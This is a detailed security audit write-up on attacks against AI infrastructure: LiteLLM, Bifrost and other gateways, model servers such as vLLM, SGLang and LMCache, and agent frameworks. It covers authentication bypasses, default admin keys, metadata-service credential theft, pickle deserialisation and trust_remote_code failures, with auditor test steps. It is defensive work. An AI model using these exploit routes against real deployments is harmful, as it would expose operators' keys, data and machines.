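In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (August 2026), Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath describe intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server (which retrieves documents for language models), and a Kestra server (which runs automated workflows).

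The report states with high confidence that the LiteLLM intruder entered through the exposed gateway, but describes the route only as "consistent with" the combination of the command flaw and the Starlette flaw. An attacker who used a stolen key and the command flaw, without the Starlette flaw, would probably have left similar traces on the machine. The report is therefore good evidence of an attack on the gateway, but it doesn't prove that the attacker used a malformed Host header.

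The gateway process began launching shells and Python programs. One of them read the process's environment variables, a common place to keep settings, and sent out the provider keys, the master key and the database connection string. The intruder also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and removed rival miners' scheduled tasks. Later, another program used the stolen connection string to log in to the gateway's database and copy its model settings and virtual keys. This required no further flaw because the connection string contained a valid password. Finally, the intruder added an SSH key (a credential for remote login) to a service account, so upgrading LiteLLM would not have removed their access.

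The RAGFlow intruder wanted model providers' keys rather than computing power. The first sign was a request that made the server contact an outside address. Several days later, the attacker ran code inside the application and added a hidden file that loaded whenever the service started. The file copied each key as an administrator entered it. If the owner had replaced the stolen keys without removing the file, the attacker would have got the new ones too. Gund and Maniath don't attribute this intrusion to a particular flaw.

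They think the intruder probably got into Kestra through an authentication bypass, CVE-2026-49869. An attacker who bypassed the login could define a workflow that ran shell commands, a standard use of Kestra workflows. The combined LiteLLM flaws also exposed a function that runs commands through a login bypass. In Kestra's case, the intruder then used the server's access to Docker, the software that manages containers, to read other containers' environment variables, and installed a miner.

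The intruders in these three cases understood the software well enough to look for the secrets specific to it. Three cases are too few to show how often such attacks happen, and Microsoft sells products that detect them. For the lamp shop, Microsoft's most useful advice is to move provider keys from environment variables to a managed secret store, and to let the gateway connect only to the destinations it needs. An alert when the gateway starts a shell would also help, because routing model requests doesn't normally require one.

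### Remedies and their limits

Upgrading Starlette is the obvious first step. Version 1.0.1 checks the Host header against the standard before using it to rebuild the address. If the header is malformed, it uses the server's own address instead, according to the official description on Tenable's website. This protects middleware without anyone having to rewrite it, but only where the operator has upgraded that copy of Starlette, and the lamp shop has five copies to check. OSTIF warns that AI tools often bundle their own Starlette, so operators have to inspect container images as well as the list of packages installed on the host.

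Starlette 1.0.1 also left a related problem unfixed. It still rebuilt the address by joining the pieces and parsing the result, so a path that didn't begin with a slash could change the host name. OSV (2026) lists this as CVE-2026-54282, fixed in Starlette 1.3.0. Code that trusted `request.url.hostname` was at risk, so operators who stopped at 1.0.1 needed to upgrade again.

Developers can instead make their checks read `scope["path"]`, the value the router uses. This removes the conflict over the Host header in any version of Starlette, but it fails if they overlook any place where their code, or a package they use, reads `request.url.path`. Matching on paths has other weaknesses. Trylesinski mentions trailing slashes, upper and lower case, and encoded characters. If a rule doesn't recognise a form of the path that the router accepts, the check and the router again interpret the request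 differently. LiteLLM's experience supports this warning. After its fix in 1.84.0, it made further changes to path handling and added them to three release series.

A strict reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of the application, can reject malformed Host headers before they reach Python. OSTIF reports that nginx, Apache and Cloudflare stop X41's demonstration by default. This is often the quickest protection for software that an operator can't upgrade. The proxy doesn't protect against a client that can connect to the Python server directly, such as an intruder on the internal network. Some applications also take the host name from `X-Forwarded-Host`, a header that proxies use to pass on the original name. A proxy may check Host and let a malformed `X-Forwarded-Host` through, so the scanner that Nemesis describes tries both. LiteLLM advises that a proxy doesn't fully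 replace the upgrade.

People disagree about how many servers had that protection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) states that most LiteLLM deployments are not affected, because another layer in front of them validates or normalises the Host header. A write-up on the security site Secwest, which OSTIF links to for details of the flaw, answers such reassurances by pointing out that people in research labs and on internal networks routinely run these servers without a proxy. Both could be right about different groups of users, and neither gives a count. An operator can test in minutes whether a particular server is protected.

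The most durable remedy is to attach the authentication check to the endpoint. In FastAPI, a developer can use `Depends()` or `Security()` to declare that a function requires a valid user. FastAPI runs the check after the router has chosen the function, so the check doesn't need to interpret the path. A developer may forget to declare the check on a new endpoint, which leaves that endpoint without one. Attaching the check to a whole group of endpoints reduces that risk.

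Even an attached check fails if it consults the rebuilt path, for instance to see whether the route is public. When reviewing code, the auditor should therefore write down the value each check reads and the value the guarded function uses. If the two values come from different places, the auditor should try to make them differ.

For the lamp shop, I'd be reluctant to rely on any one of these.

The shop's developers can upgrade all five copies, attach the login check to the front end's endpoints, and keep a strict proxy in front to guard against similar errors. Afterwards they should repeat X41's test on each server by sending a request with a malformed Host header and no key, and confirm that the server still refuses it.

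### Who should have fixed it

Trylesinski argues that the vulnerability came from the way people wrote and deployed applications, not from Starlette's intended behavior. The router always ran the right function, and an attack worked only if an application based its access decisions on the rebuilt path and no proxy rejected the header. He agrees with another developer, Giovanni Barillari, that access decisions shouldn't depend on the path, host or query.

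Some companies that use Starlette made a similar distinction. Anyscale's *Security Advisory* (2026) described the upgrade as urgent for customers whose own middleware restricted routes, and as only good practice for others. Red Hat also assessed each of its products separately.

Trylesinski is right that the pattern is fragile. But developers can't tell from the name `request.url.path` that the client can falsify it, and X41 found several popular projects that had relied on it. When so many teams make the same mistake with a library, the most practical fix is to change the library, whoever was at fault. OSTIF makes this argument when it describes a "responsibility gap" in which, without a patch in Starlette, thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves.

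The two sides also disagree about the disclosure. The Secwest write-up criticizes Starlette for releasing the fix quietly, with too low a severity rating and no warning to the wider ecosystem, after the proposed patch had waited almost three months. OSTIF shares the concern about the rating and reports that users were slow to upgrade. But it defends the maintainer, who "owed us nothing" and was handling many other security reports at the time, and asks readers to donate to him.

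Trylesinski complains that X41's first message set a deadline of about a month and proposed a call within days, although the maintainers have full-time jobs and work on Starlette in their free time. He adds that X41 apologised and relaxed the deadline when he objected. He also criticises the flaw's brand name, logo and internet-wide scanner.

His strongest objection is to X41's suggestion, near the end, of publishing the advisory before a patch was available. Early publication would have let operators install a proxy or change their middleware without waiting for Starlette. But attackers would have had the same information. Many operators were slow to install even a finished patch, and they would probably have been slower still to rewrite their own code.

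## Missing authentication and excessive rights in gateways and tool servers

The Starlette flaw let callers bypass a key check that developers had written. Many gateways and tool servers have allowed unauthorized access for simpler reasons. Sometimes nobody had set a key, and sometimes the software accepted a made-up key or let an ordinary user's key access administrator functions.

Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorisation decides what that caller may do. People often describe any failure of either as "no access control", but an auditor needs to keep three failures apart:

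- Missing authentication: the server doesn't ask for proof of identity.
- Faulty authentication: the server asks for proof but accepts proof it should reject.
- Excessive rights: the server knows who is calling and lets them do too much.

Each failure needs its own test and repair. A request with no credential exposes missing authentication. Faulty authentication may show up only when the auditor sends a bad credential, such as an invented token. To find excessive rights, the auditor needs a valid credential belonging to someone who should have few rights. Adding a login page doesn't fix excessive rights, such as the lamp shop's missing ownership check, because the attacker can simply log in.

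### Why a gateway raises the stakes

A gateway holds the keys to every model provider its owner uses, whereas a web application usually holds only its own secrets. The gateway also handles every prompt and reply, and may connect to internal tools. It often has a cloud identity, which is a set of permissions that the cloud provider attaches to a machine so that its programs can use storage or databases without a stored password. Anyone who can run code on that machine can usually use those permissions.

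If authentication is missing or faulty, a stranger gets all of this at once. Excessive rights matter more on a gateway than on most servers because a gateway's purpose is to issue keys. A large company may give one to every team, and if a role check is missing, any of those keys could give its holder administrator rights.

In October 2026 an intruder used a token with excessive rights to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, though the attack did not go through the gateway itself. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how a master key for the developers' Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents, got into a public code repository in May. Staff noticed quickly and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the intruder used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The platform needed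 the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the organisation owner's account and gave control over every repository. Eleven days later the intruder used this access to publish the malicious version, 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI, the main Python package registry, for more than an hour and a half.

The platform required a key, and the intruder had a valid one. With a token limited to proposing changes, the intruder would have had much more work to do. Wang reports that the intruder searched the company's other internal systems mainly for keys to model providers.

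### Wiz's scan of LiteLLM

In February 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of them either accepted `sk-1234`, the example master key in LiteLLM's documentation, or required no authentication.

The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that, of the 294 gateways that accepted the example key, 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything. The other 103 did check the key, but they still used the example value, which was in a public setup guide.

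Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM's master key was the administrator's credential, and setting it also turned authentication on. A gateway started without the key, even by mistake, gave every caller the administrator role, the highest on the server.

Wiz wanted to know whether an intruder could do more than run up a bill for model calls. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM's code for features that execute or forward user input. The features they examined included the MCP endpoint, custom guardrails and pass-through routes.

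#### An endpoint that accepted any token

LiteLLM can act as a gateway to MCP servers as well as models. Its MCP endpoint had separate authentication code because it had to accept both LiteLLM keys and OAuth tokens issued by outside services such as GitHub. LiteLLM would pass the OAuth tokens on to the MCP server.

The code first tried the token as a LiteLLM key. If that failed, it treated the token as one meant for an outside service, created an empty identity and continued. But it could not distinguish a real GitHub token from an invented string. According to Shriki, a one-character token opened a session, and Wiz confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of internet-facing gateways. Attackers have since exploited it.

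MITRE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) classifies this flaw as both improper authentication and missing authentication, which is understandable because the check ran but its result had no effect. For testing, it belongs under improper authentication, because the faulty branch ran only if the request carried an authorisation header. An auditor who sent a request with no token wouldn't have triggered it.

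The configuration determined what the caller could reach. LiteLLM's `allow_all_keys` setting makes an MCP server available to every user, and the empty identity counted as a user. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* appears to describe the same bypass under another number and lists only MCP servers with that setting as reachable. LiteLLM's documentation recommended the setting for low-risk tools such as internal knowledge bases, but letting strangers query a knowledge base is not low-risk, even if letting colleagues query it may be.

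The two records also give different fixed versions. Red Hat lists 1.81.16, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, lists 1.84.0. The later version is the safer choice. The lamp shop's front end connects directly to its MCP servers, so this flaw would have exposed neither server.

#### From administrator to root

A guardrail is a check that the gateway runs on prompts or replies, for example to remove card numbers. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python. Its endpoint for testing a guardrail ran the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate it from the rest of the system. The endpoints that saved a guardrail for real use did not apply the same protection, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026). An administrator could therefore run any Python code inside the gateway. In Wiz's test, the code ran inside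 the gateway's container as root, the account with full rights. If a gateway had no key or used the example key, a stranger could also run code this way.

LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.82.0. A separate flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026), let code escape from the sandbox and was fixed in 1.83.10. The default Docker image ran the gateway as root, which made any escape more useful to an attacker.

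LiteLLM scored the severity of CVE-2026-59821 at 2.1 out of 10, or low, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2 because arbitrary code in the gateway process exposes everything the process holds. Both scores apply to an attacker who already has a privileged account. Red Hat's score seems more accurate for a well-configured gateway, where permission to edit guardrails shouldn't include permission to read every secret on the server. Neither score fits an older gateway with no master key, because an attacker needs no account there.

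#### From the gateway to the cloud account

Wiz's last step used pass-through routes, which forward requests to an address that an administrator chooses. LiteLLM doesn't check whether that address is internal. Cloud machines typically get the credentials for their cloud identity from a metadata service, at an internal address that outsiders can't reach. Wiz made the gateway forward a request there and received the credentials in the reply. A newer version of Amazon's metadata service requires special headers, partly to hinder such attacks, but LiteLLM can forward headers that the caller chooses, so the requirement didn't stop Wiz.

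The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real deployment. The feature has no CVE and no fix, since LiteLLM's threat model treats administrators as trusted. Operators have to limit the damage themselves by blocking the gateway from the metadata service, unless it needs access, and by giving the gateway's cloud identity very few permissions.

#### What the scan could not see

The 9.6% applies only to one group of machines in one month. When Wiz scanned again in August, it found more than 85,000 apparent gateways but thought most were honeypots (decoys that record attacks) or test systems. The two counts aren't comparable, so there is no current figure. Some gateways in the February scan may also have been decoys.

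Shodan doesn't list gateways on private networks, where most careful operators would put them. The share with no key could be higher there, because operators feel safer, or lower, because companies with private networks tend to have security staff. The scan also tried only one key, so it would have counted a gateway with the key `password` as safe.

An accepted key also doesn't show what an attacker could have reached through the gateway. Some of the 294 gateways may have been abandoned experiments with no provider keys, while others may have belonged to companies and had a powerful cloud identity attached. The percentage is good evidence that operators leave gateways open, but it gives little indication of how much attackers could have taken.

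### Valid keys that opened too much

Excessive rights are an older problem in LiteLLM. In March 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-0628* (2025) recorded that view-only users received a key at login that gave them access to all administrator functions. The command flaw that Horizon3.ai combined with the Starlette bypass was also an excessive-rights flaw.

CVE-2026-35029 affected the endpoint that changes the gateway's configuration. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), any logged-in user could use it to read files on the server, overwrite the administrator's login details, or make the gateway load their own Python code. The record lists no configuration workaround, and its only advice is to give out fewer keys.

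The security company Check Point published details of this flaw and a second one, CVE-2026-59823, in October 2026. According to *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026), an attacker could use the second flaw to redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to their own server and capture the provider keys. Sources again disagree about which version contains the fix. OSV gives 1.83.0 for the configuration flaw, while *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) gives 1.83.9 for both.

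Role checks can also fail because a single field is unprotected. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how a non-administrator could create a key and choose which routes it opened, including routes reserved for administrators (CVE-2026-47101). With that key, the user could reach the function that updates user records and change their own role to administrator, because LiteLLM did not protect the role field (CVE-2026-47102). The sandbox escape normally required an administrator's credential, which a user could obtain through these two flaws. Obsidian scored the whole chain at 9.9.

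Later in October, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that affected only deployments with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach the gateway, even without an account, could become an administrator and, in some configurations, run code on the host. LiteLLM (2026) finished the fix on 6 October and gave it privately to enterprise customers for three weeks, reasoning that anyone can now ask an AI model to find the flaw by reading a public patch. The private period ran a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure every affected customer had upgraded.

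LiteLLM released the public fixes on 27 October in versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5. The security site OffSeq (2026) lists the same four versions in its copy of the record for CVE-2026-145672, published on 6 December. The record describes a flaw that lets an unauthenticated caller read files, scores it 10.0 and lists no known exploitation. This flaw may be the October one under a new description, or a separate one that LiteLLM fixed in the same releases. Either way, operators who installed one of those versions in October have the fix. Anyone choosing a newer version should avoid 1.107.0, the malicious release.

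### The argument over insecure defaults

An insecure default is a setting that leaves software open unless the operator changes it. LiteLLM has shipped one, and so has PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, which had a server with authentication off by default (CVE-2026-44338).

Bifrost, another open-source gateway, had the same default on its management interface. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found a way to exploit it (CVE-2026-90898, severity score 9.8). Like LiteLLM, Bifrost can start local MCP servers from a command in their configuration. A caller without credentials could register such a server, and Bifrost ran the command immediately. A related flaw, CVE-2026-86242, let callers register a plugin from a web address. Version 2.0.0 fixed only the plugin flaw, so operators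 need version 2.1.0 to fix both.

Maintainers usually answer that they built such services for private networks. The vLLM project leaves operators to isolate traffic between machines, and LiteLLM's security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key, as "explicitly not in ...". This view is reasonable because a developer trying out a gateway on a laptop gains little from a password, and no maintainer can stop an operator from ignoring the instructions. LiteLLM instructs readers of its setup guide to replace the example key before any real use. About 94% of the gateways in Wiz's February scan had a master key of some kind.

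Auditors reply that software gets deployed in settings its developers didn't intend. This can happen with Bifrost without anyone making an obvious mistake. Run as an ordinary program, it accepts management connections only from the same machine, so the missing password is fairly harmless. But its official Docker image accepts them on every network interface. If an operator publishes the container's port, as is normal, the management interface is open to the host's network. Even a private network may contain a program like the lamp shop's web MCP server, which fetches addresses that strangers supply.

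For functions that run code or reveal keys, the auditors' argument is stronger. A gateway could generate a random key when it first starts and print it on the screen. An experimenter would have to copy it once, and neither a missing key nor a published example key could expose the server. The maintainers have moved some way towards this position. In version 1.82.0, LiteLLM stopped granting administrator rights to everyone, and Bifrost 2.1.0 does not let unauthenticated callers register a command-based MCP server. But as of September 2026, LiteLLM's guide still contained the example key `sk-1234`.

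A scanner that only compares versions with a list of CVEs can't report LiteLLM's rule that everyone was an administrator if no key existed, because that rule never received a CVE. It also can't detect an example key on a fully upgraded server.

### Checks at this layer

In the main part of the audit, the auditor sends the same request with different credentials to each route on the live server. Every route is tested because one part of a gateway may have its own authentication code, as LiteLLM's MCP endpoint did. The server should refuse every request in the table.

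| Credential | Request | Failure it exposes | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any protected function | Missing authentication | Bifrost, CVE-2026-90898 |
| Invented token | Any protected function | Faulty authentication | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 |
| Example key from the setup guide | Any protected function | Published secret | 103 gateways in Wiz's scan |
| Valid key with a read-only role | Change the configuration | Excessive rights | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35029 |
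| Valid key with an ordinary role | Change its own role or permitted routes | Excessive rights | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102 |

Some of these functions start programs or overwrite settings, so the auditor should test them on a copy of the server with dummy keys. Check Point's advice to "verify permissions in practice" matters because LiteLLM's configuration looked correct even though users with limited roles could do almost anything.

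The auditor reads the code to see what happens after an authentication check fails. The request should end there, and any branch that continues with an empty or default identity needs a strong justification. The auditor also starts a test copy of the gateway or tool server with no key set. The copy should refuse to start or reject every caller.

The auditor then checks the settings around the program. This includes listing the addresses on which the management interface listens, from inside and outside the container, and checking that the process doesn't run as root. From the gateway's machine, the auditor tries to reach the cloud metadata service and reads the permissions of the machine's cloud identity. In the lamp shop, the gateway calls its own model server and one commercial provider, both with ordinary keys, so it probably needs no cloud permissions.

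Auditors should also compare what each stored credential allows with what its user needs. A token that belongs to a person, particularly an owner or administrator, is a warning sign because it gives a program all of that person's rights when the program may need only one. After staff replace an exposed key, someone should check that the old one no longer works. This test takes a minute and would have caught the key that LiteLLM's developers left active from May to October.

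Upgrading isn't enough if a management interface has been open to outsiders. JFrog advises operators of exposed Bifrost gateways to assume that an intruder got in and to replace both the virtual keys and the providers' keys. An attacker who still has access could collect the replacements, as in the RAGFlow intrusion, so it is safer to rebuild the gateway on a clean machine first and issue the new keys there.

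## Data that gets run as code

Some of the LiteLLM flaws gave outsiders access to functions built to run commands, such as the one that starts local MCP servers. Model servers and agent frameworks have often accidentally let outsiders run commands too. They receive something their developers think of as data, such as a cached result, a model's settings or a tool argument, and pass it to a component that executes any instructions in that data.

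A component has this kind of flaw if it can execute the data it receives and the person who supplied that data has no right to choose what runs on the machine. Python running the lamp shop's own code meets only the first condition. Both conditions could hold for messages between the shop's two vLLM machines, the model files from Hugging Face, and the model's output.

### Messages between server processes

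Two processes can't normally share objects in memory, so one turns an object into bytes and the other rebuilds it. The rebuilding is called deserialisation. JSON, a common text format, can describe only text, numbers, true and false, empty values, lists and dictionaries. Python's own format, pickle, can rebuild almost any Python object, including instances of the developers' own classes.

Pickle can do this because its bytes are a short program, which a simple interpreter inside Python runs. The instructions can store text, make a list, or import a function and call it with given values. Normally the call creates a harmless object. But whoever wrote the bytes can name almost any function that Python can import, and some functions start other programs. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the finished object comes too late to prevent it. The model server LMDeploy checked each message's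 type only after pickle had loaded the message, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*.

Many model servers use the ZeroMQ library to pass messages between their processes. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, without checking who sent it. This is usually tolerable on a single machine, but once an operator spreads the server over several machines, anyone who can reach the port may be able to run code on the server by sending a malicious pickle.

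#### How the pattern spread

The security company Oligo found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, all of which run models, and published its findings in *ShadowMQ* in November 2025. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) called Meta's flaw the root cause.

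SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo says that Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, but Oligo documents no copying from Meta to vLLM. Developers at Meta and vLLM may have independently chosen the same convenient function. An auditor who searches only for copied files would miss such cases, so it's better to search for every call that loads a pickle and trace where the pickled bytes come from.

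Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets (network endpoints) open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers. The number of vulnerable servers is unknown, because plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ and an open socket doesn't prove that the program behind it loads pickles.

The pattern kept appearing in 2026, mostly in features that divide one model's work among machines. SGLang, whose earlier fixes Oligo had called incomplete, received two more CVE identifiers in March. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) covers a flaw in its image and video generation module. The other identifier covers a flaw in its disaggregation module, which lets different machines process the prompt and generate the reply. Orca Security scored both flaws at 9.8 and said no fix was available at the time, but noted that operators have to switch these features on. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890*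 (2026) recorded the same mistake in an SGLang backup subsystem.

OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes a flaw that lets data run as code in KTransformers, another program for running models. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes the same kind of flaw in AITER, a library for AMD's AI chips, where one message could run code on every remote worker at once.

A search limited to ZeroMQ would miss LightLLM. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*, this model server passed data from WebSockets (a standard for two-way web connections) straight to pickle. In September, LightLLM received another CVE identifier for unsafe deserialisation, also rated critical, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026).

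Blocking incoming connections doesn't always help either. LMDeploy took its peer's address from a web request and connected to it, so a caller could point the server at their own machine and have it fetch the malicious message from there.

#### PyNcclPipe and LMCache

vLLM's PyNcclPipe flaw, CVE-2025-47277, didn't involve ZeroMQ. PyNcclPipe moves the KV cache, the intermediate results for text the model has already read, from one machine to another. The bulk data travels between graphics processors, while small control messages travel separately, and vLLM unpickled those. The flaw affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only when an operator used this feature with vLLM's old engine. Three parties reported it independently, according to OSV.

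This was the component that listened on every network interface despite the `--kv-ip` setting. The fix in version 0.8.5 restricted it to the private address. The advisory doesn't mention removing pickle, so a hostile machine on the private network could probably still have run code. Only weeks earlier, vLLM had fixed a similar flaw in its integration with Mooncake, another system for moving cached results, according to OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025).

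LMCache, an add-on that stores and shares KV caches for servers such as vLLM, had the ZeroMQ version of the problem. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server. One type of message contained a pickle, which the server unpacked before checking the message's type. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, when no fix existed.

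LMCache has since fixed the flaw. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists versions 0.3.9 and later as affected, with 0.5.6 the first safe release. Version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with MessagePack, a compact format for plain data, and accepts only a fixed list of types. Because the message format changed, operators will probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

How the operator started LMCache determined whether its server was exposed. LMCache never opened the port when it ran inside a single vLLM process. The separate server listened only on its own machine by default, but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, made it listen on every network interface. The official containers ran the server as root. Version 0.5.6 also changes the examples and containers, but an operator who copied the old example still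 has the old setting.

The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports against LMCache, alleging, among other things, that some network services run commands without requiring a login. The maintainers hadn't confirmed the reports when The Hacker News published its article, so even an upgraded server may be unsafe to expose to a wider network.

These projects' fixes differ in what they still allow. The LMDeploy entry draws on MITRE's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026).

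| Software and flaw | Repair | Who could still run code through pickle there |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | JSON | Nobody |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | A newer engine became the default | Anyone who takes over the main machine or redirects the other machines' connections to it, if an operator still runs the old engine across machines |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | HMAC, a check that the sender holds a shared secret | Anyone with the secret |
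| vLLM PyNcclPipe, CVE-2025-47277 | Listens only on the private address | Probably anyone on the private network |
| Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | MessagePack | Nobody |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | JSON, from version 0.16.0 | Nobody |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | MessagePack with a list of permitted types | Nobody |

The LMCache flaw is listed under missing authentication rather than unsafe deserialisation. That is accurate, since the port had no authentication, but a database search for deserialisation flaws by category would miss it. Adding authentication alone would also have been a weaker fix than removing the unsafe deserialisation, because an intruder on any one worker could still have taken over the cache server.

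### Model files and `trust_remote_code`

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, and older weight files are often Python pickles. A small file, `config.json`, describes the model's structure. If the structure is new, the publisher can add Python code that implements it, and the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` names the class to load. That class can be in someone else's repository.

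Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs code supplied by a model's publisher only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. vLLM has the same setting, which is off by default. Turning it on lets the publisher's code run with all the model server's permissions, by design. When it is off, loading an untrusted model should risk nothing worse than bad answers. In vLLM, that protection failed three times in four months, and a check on a related setting failed soon afterwards.

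| Flaw | Published | Why the protection failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | December 2025 | Code for a nested configuration ignored the switch | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | January 2026 | vLLM loaded modules at startup without consulting the switch | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | March 2026 | Two model files set the switch to true themselves | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | June 2026 | Python removed the check in its optimised mode | 0.22.0 |

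CVE-2025-66448, which Cybersecurity Help's *#VU119041 Protection mechanism failure in vLLM* (2025) dates to 2 December, involved a model that handles images as well as text. Such a model can have a separate configuration for its vision part nested inside the main one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* explains that vLLM's class for one NVIDIA model read `auto_map` from the nested configuration, fetched the class it named and immediately created an object from it. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to a second repository containing the malicious code, so reviewing every file in the first would not have revealed that code.

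The January flaw was broader. vLLM loaded the code named in every `auto_map` entry while working out which implementation a model needed. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) adds that the repository could be a folder on the operator's disk, so downloading the model in advance gave no protection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.8 and lists the affected versions as 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0.

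The third flaw was in the files for two models, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5. Both files called the Transformers library with `trust_remote_code=True` hardcoded, so the operator's setting had no effect on those calls. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), these lines remained after both earlier patches because they were on different code paths. NVD lists the flaw as present from version 0.10.1, so it was already there when the maintainers fixed the other two.

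An affected version puts operators at risk even if they have never used either model. The configuration determines which implementation vLLM uses, so the publisher of a malicious repository can probably select a vulnerable one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), which covers the same defect under a second number, correctly describes it as an incomplete fix of the two earlier flaws. However, it classifies the defect as path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder), which seems to be a mistake.

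CVE-2026-41523 concerned a different setting, the activation function (a small mathematical step) that some models for scoring or classifying text name in their configuration. vLLM checked that the name began with `torch.nn.modules.`, the part of PyTorch that contains such functions, and then imported it. The check was an `assert` statement, which programmers use to catch their own mistakes during development and which Python skips when started with the `-O` option. Without the check, vLLM imported any name the configuration gave. The flaw affected only servers running with `-O`, as OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) notes, and an ordinary test run would have shown the check working.

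#### Why the switch kept failing

In all four cases, the loading function accepted any code and left it to each caller to check first. One caller did not check the nested configuration's permission, another skipped the check entirely, a third set the permission itself, and the last used a check that might not run. Each fix repaired only the reported callers. According to Corgea's copy of the fourth advisory, about 20 places in vLLM call the same import function, which does no validation itself.

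The maintainers could instead move the decision into the loading function, much as FastAPI developers can attach an authentication check to an endpoint. The function would refuse to import a publisher's code unless the operator had allowed it, and it would have to read the operator's setting directly. If it accepted permission as an argument, a developer could still write `True` in the call, as happened in the third case. The fix proposed in OSV's record for that flaw is to pass the operator's setting through and stop with a clear error if the model needs code. The error must be clear because a developer whose new model won't load will be tempted to turn the check off.

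The failures were also silent. The operator had set the switch to false, the model loaded, and its answers looked normal. Requiring an API key wouldn't have prevented this, because the code ran during loading, before the server accepted any requests.

An auditor can test the switch with a model whose Python code only writes a marker file. The auditor loads it with the switch off, on an isolated machine, and checks whether the file appears. The test should include a nested configuration and use the same Python options as the production server. The test covers only the code paths the auditor thought of, so the auditor also has to search the code for every call that imports a module by name.

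### Model output that reaches an interpreter

A model's reply is text until another program interprets it. Suppose the shop's database server builds its query by pasting the order number into a line of SQL, the language of database queries. A customer could write SQL in place of the order number, the model might copy it, and the database would then execute it. Web developers have known this flaw, called SQL injection, for decades. The fix is just as old. The server sends the query and the value to the database separately, so that the database never treats the value as an instruction. A tool that runs another program should likewise pass each argument separately instead of assembling one line for a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

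vLLM's tool-call parser for Qwen3-Coder, a family of coding models, made a less visible version of the mistake. The model writes a tool call as marked-up text, and the parser has to convert each argument to the right type, for example the text "12" to a number. When the parser didn't recognise the declared type, it passed the text to `eval`, a Python function that runs its input as code. vLLM's advisory for this flaw, CVE-2025-9141, appeared in August 2025, and version 0.10.1.1 contains the fix. The flaw affected only servers whose operators had turned on automatic tool calls and chosen this parser.

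The code ran on the model server while the server was preparing its reply, before any tool call. The lamp shop left tool calling switched off in vLLM, and its front end checks tool calls before acting on them, but neither precaution would have protected it from this flaw.

Microsoft published two advisories for Semantic Kernel, its agent framework, in early 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-26030, affected an in-memory document store that agents can search in the Python version. The store's search filters are Python expressions. The framework checked each expression before evaluating it, but the check let dangerous ones through. Agents commonly let the model fill in search terms, so model output could end up in the filter. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.39.4 and advised against using the store in production.

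CVE-2026-25592, in the .NET version, affected a plugin that runs model-written Python in a remote sandbox and can copy files between the sandbox and the host. The flaw let a caller choose where on the host the plugin wrote a file. A file written to the right folder will run the next time some other program starts. Version 1.71.0 fixes the flaw.

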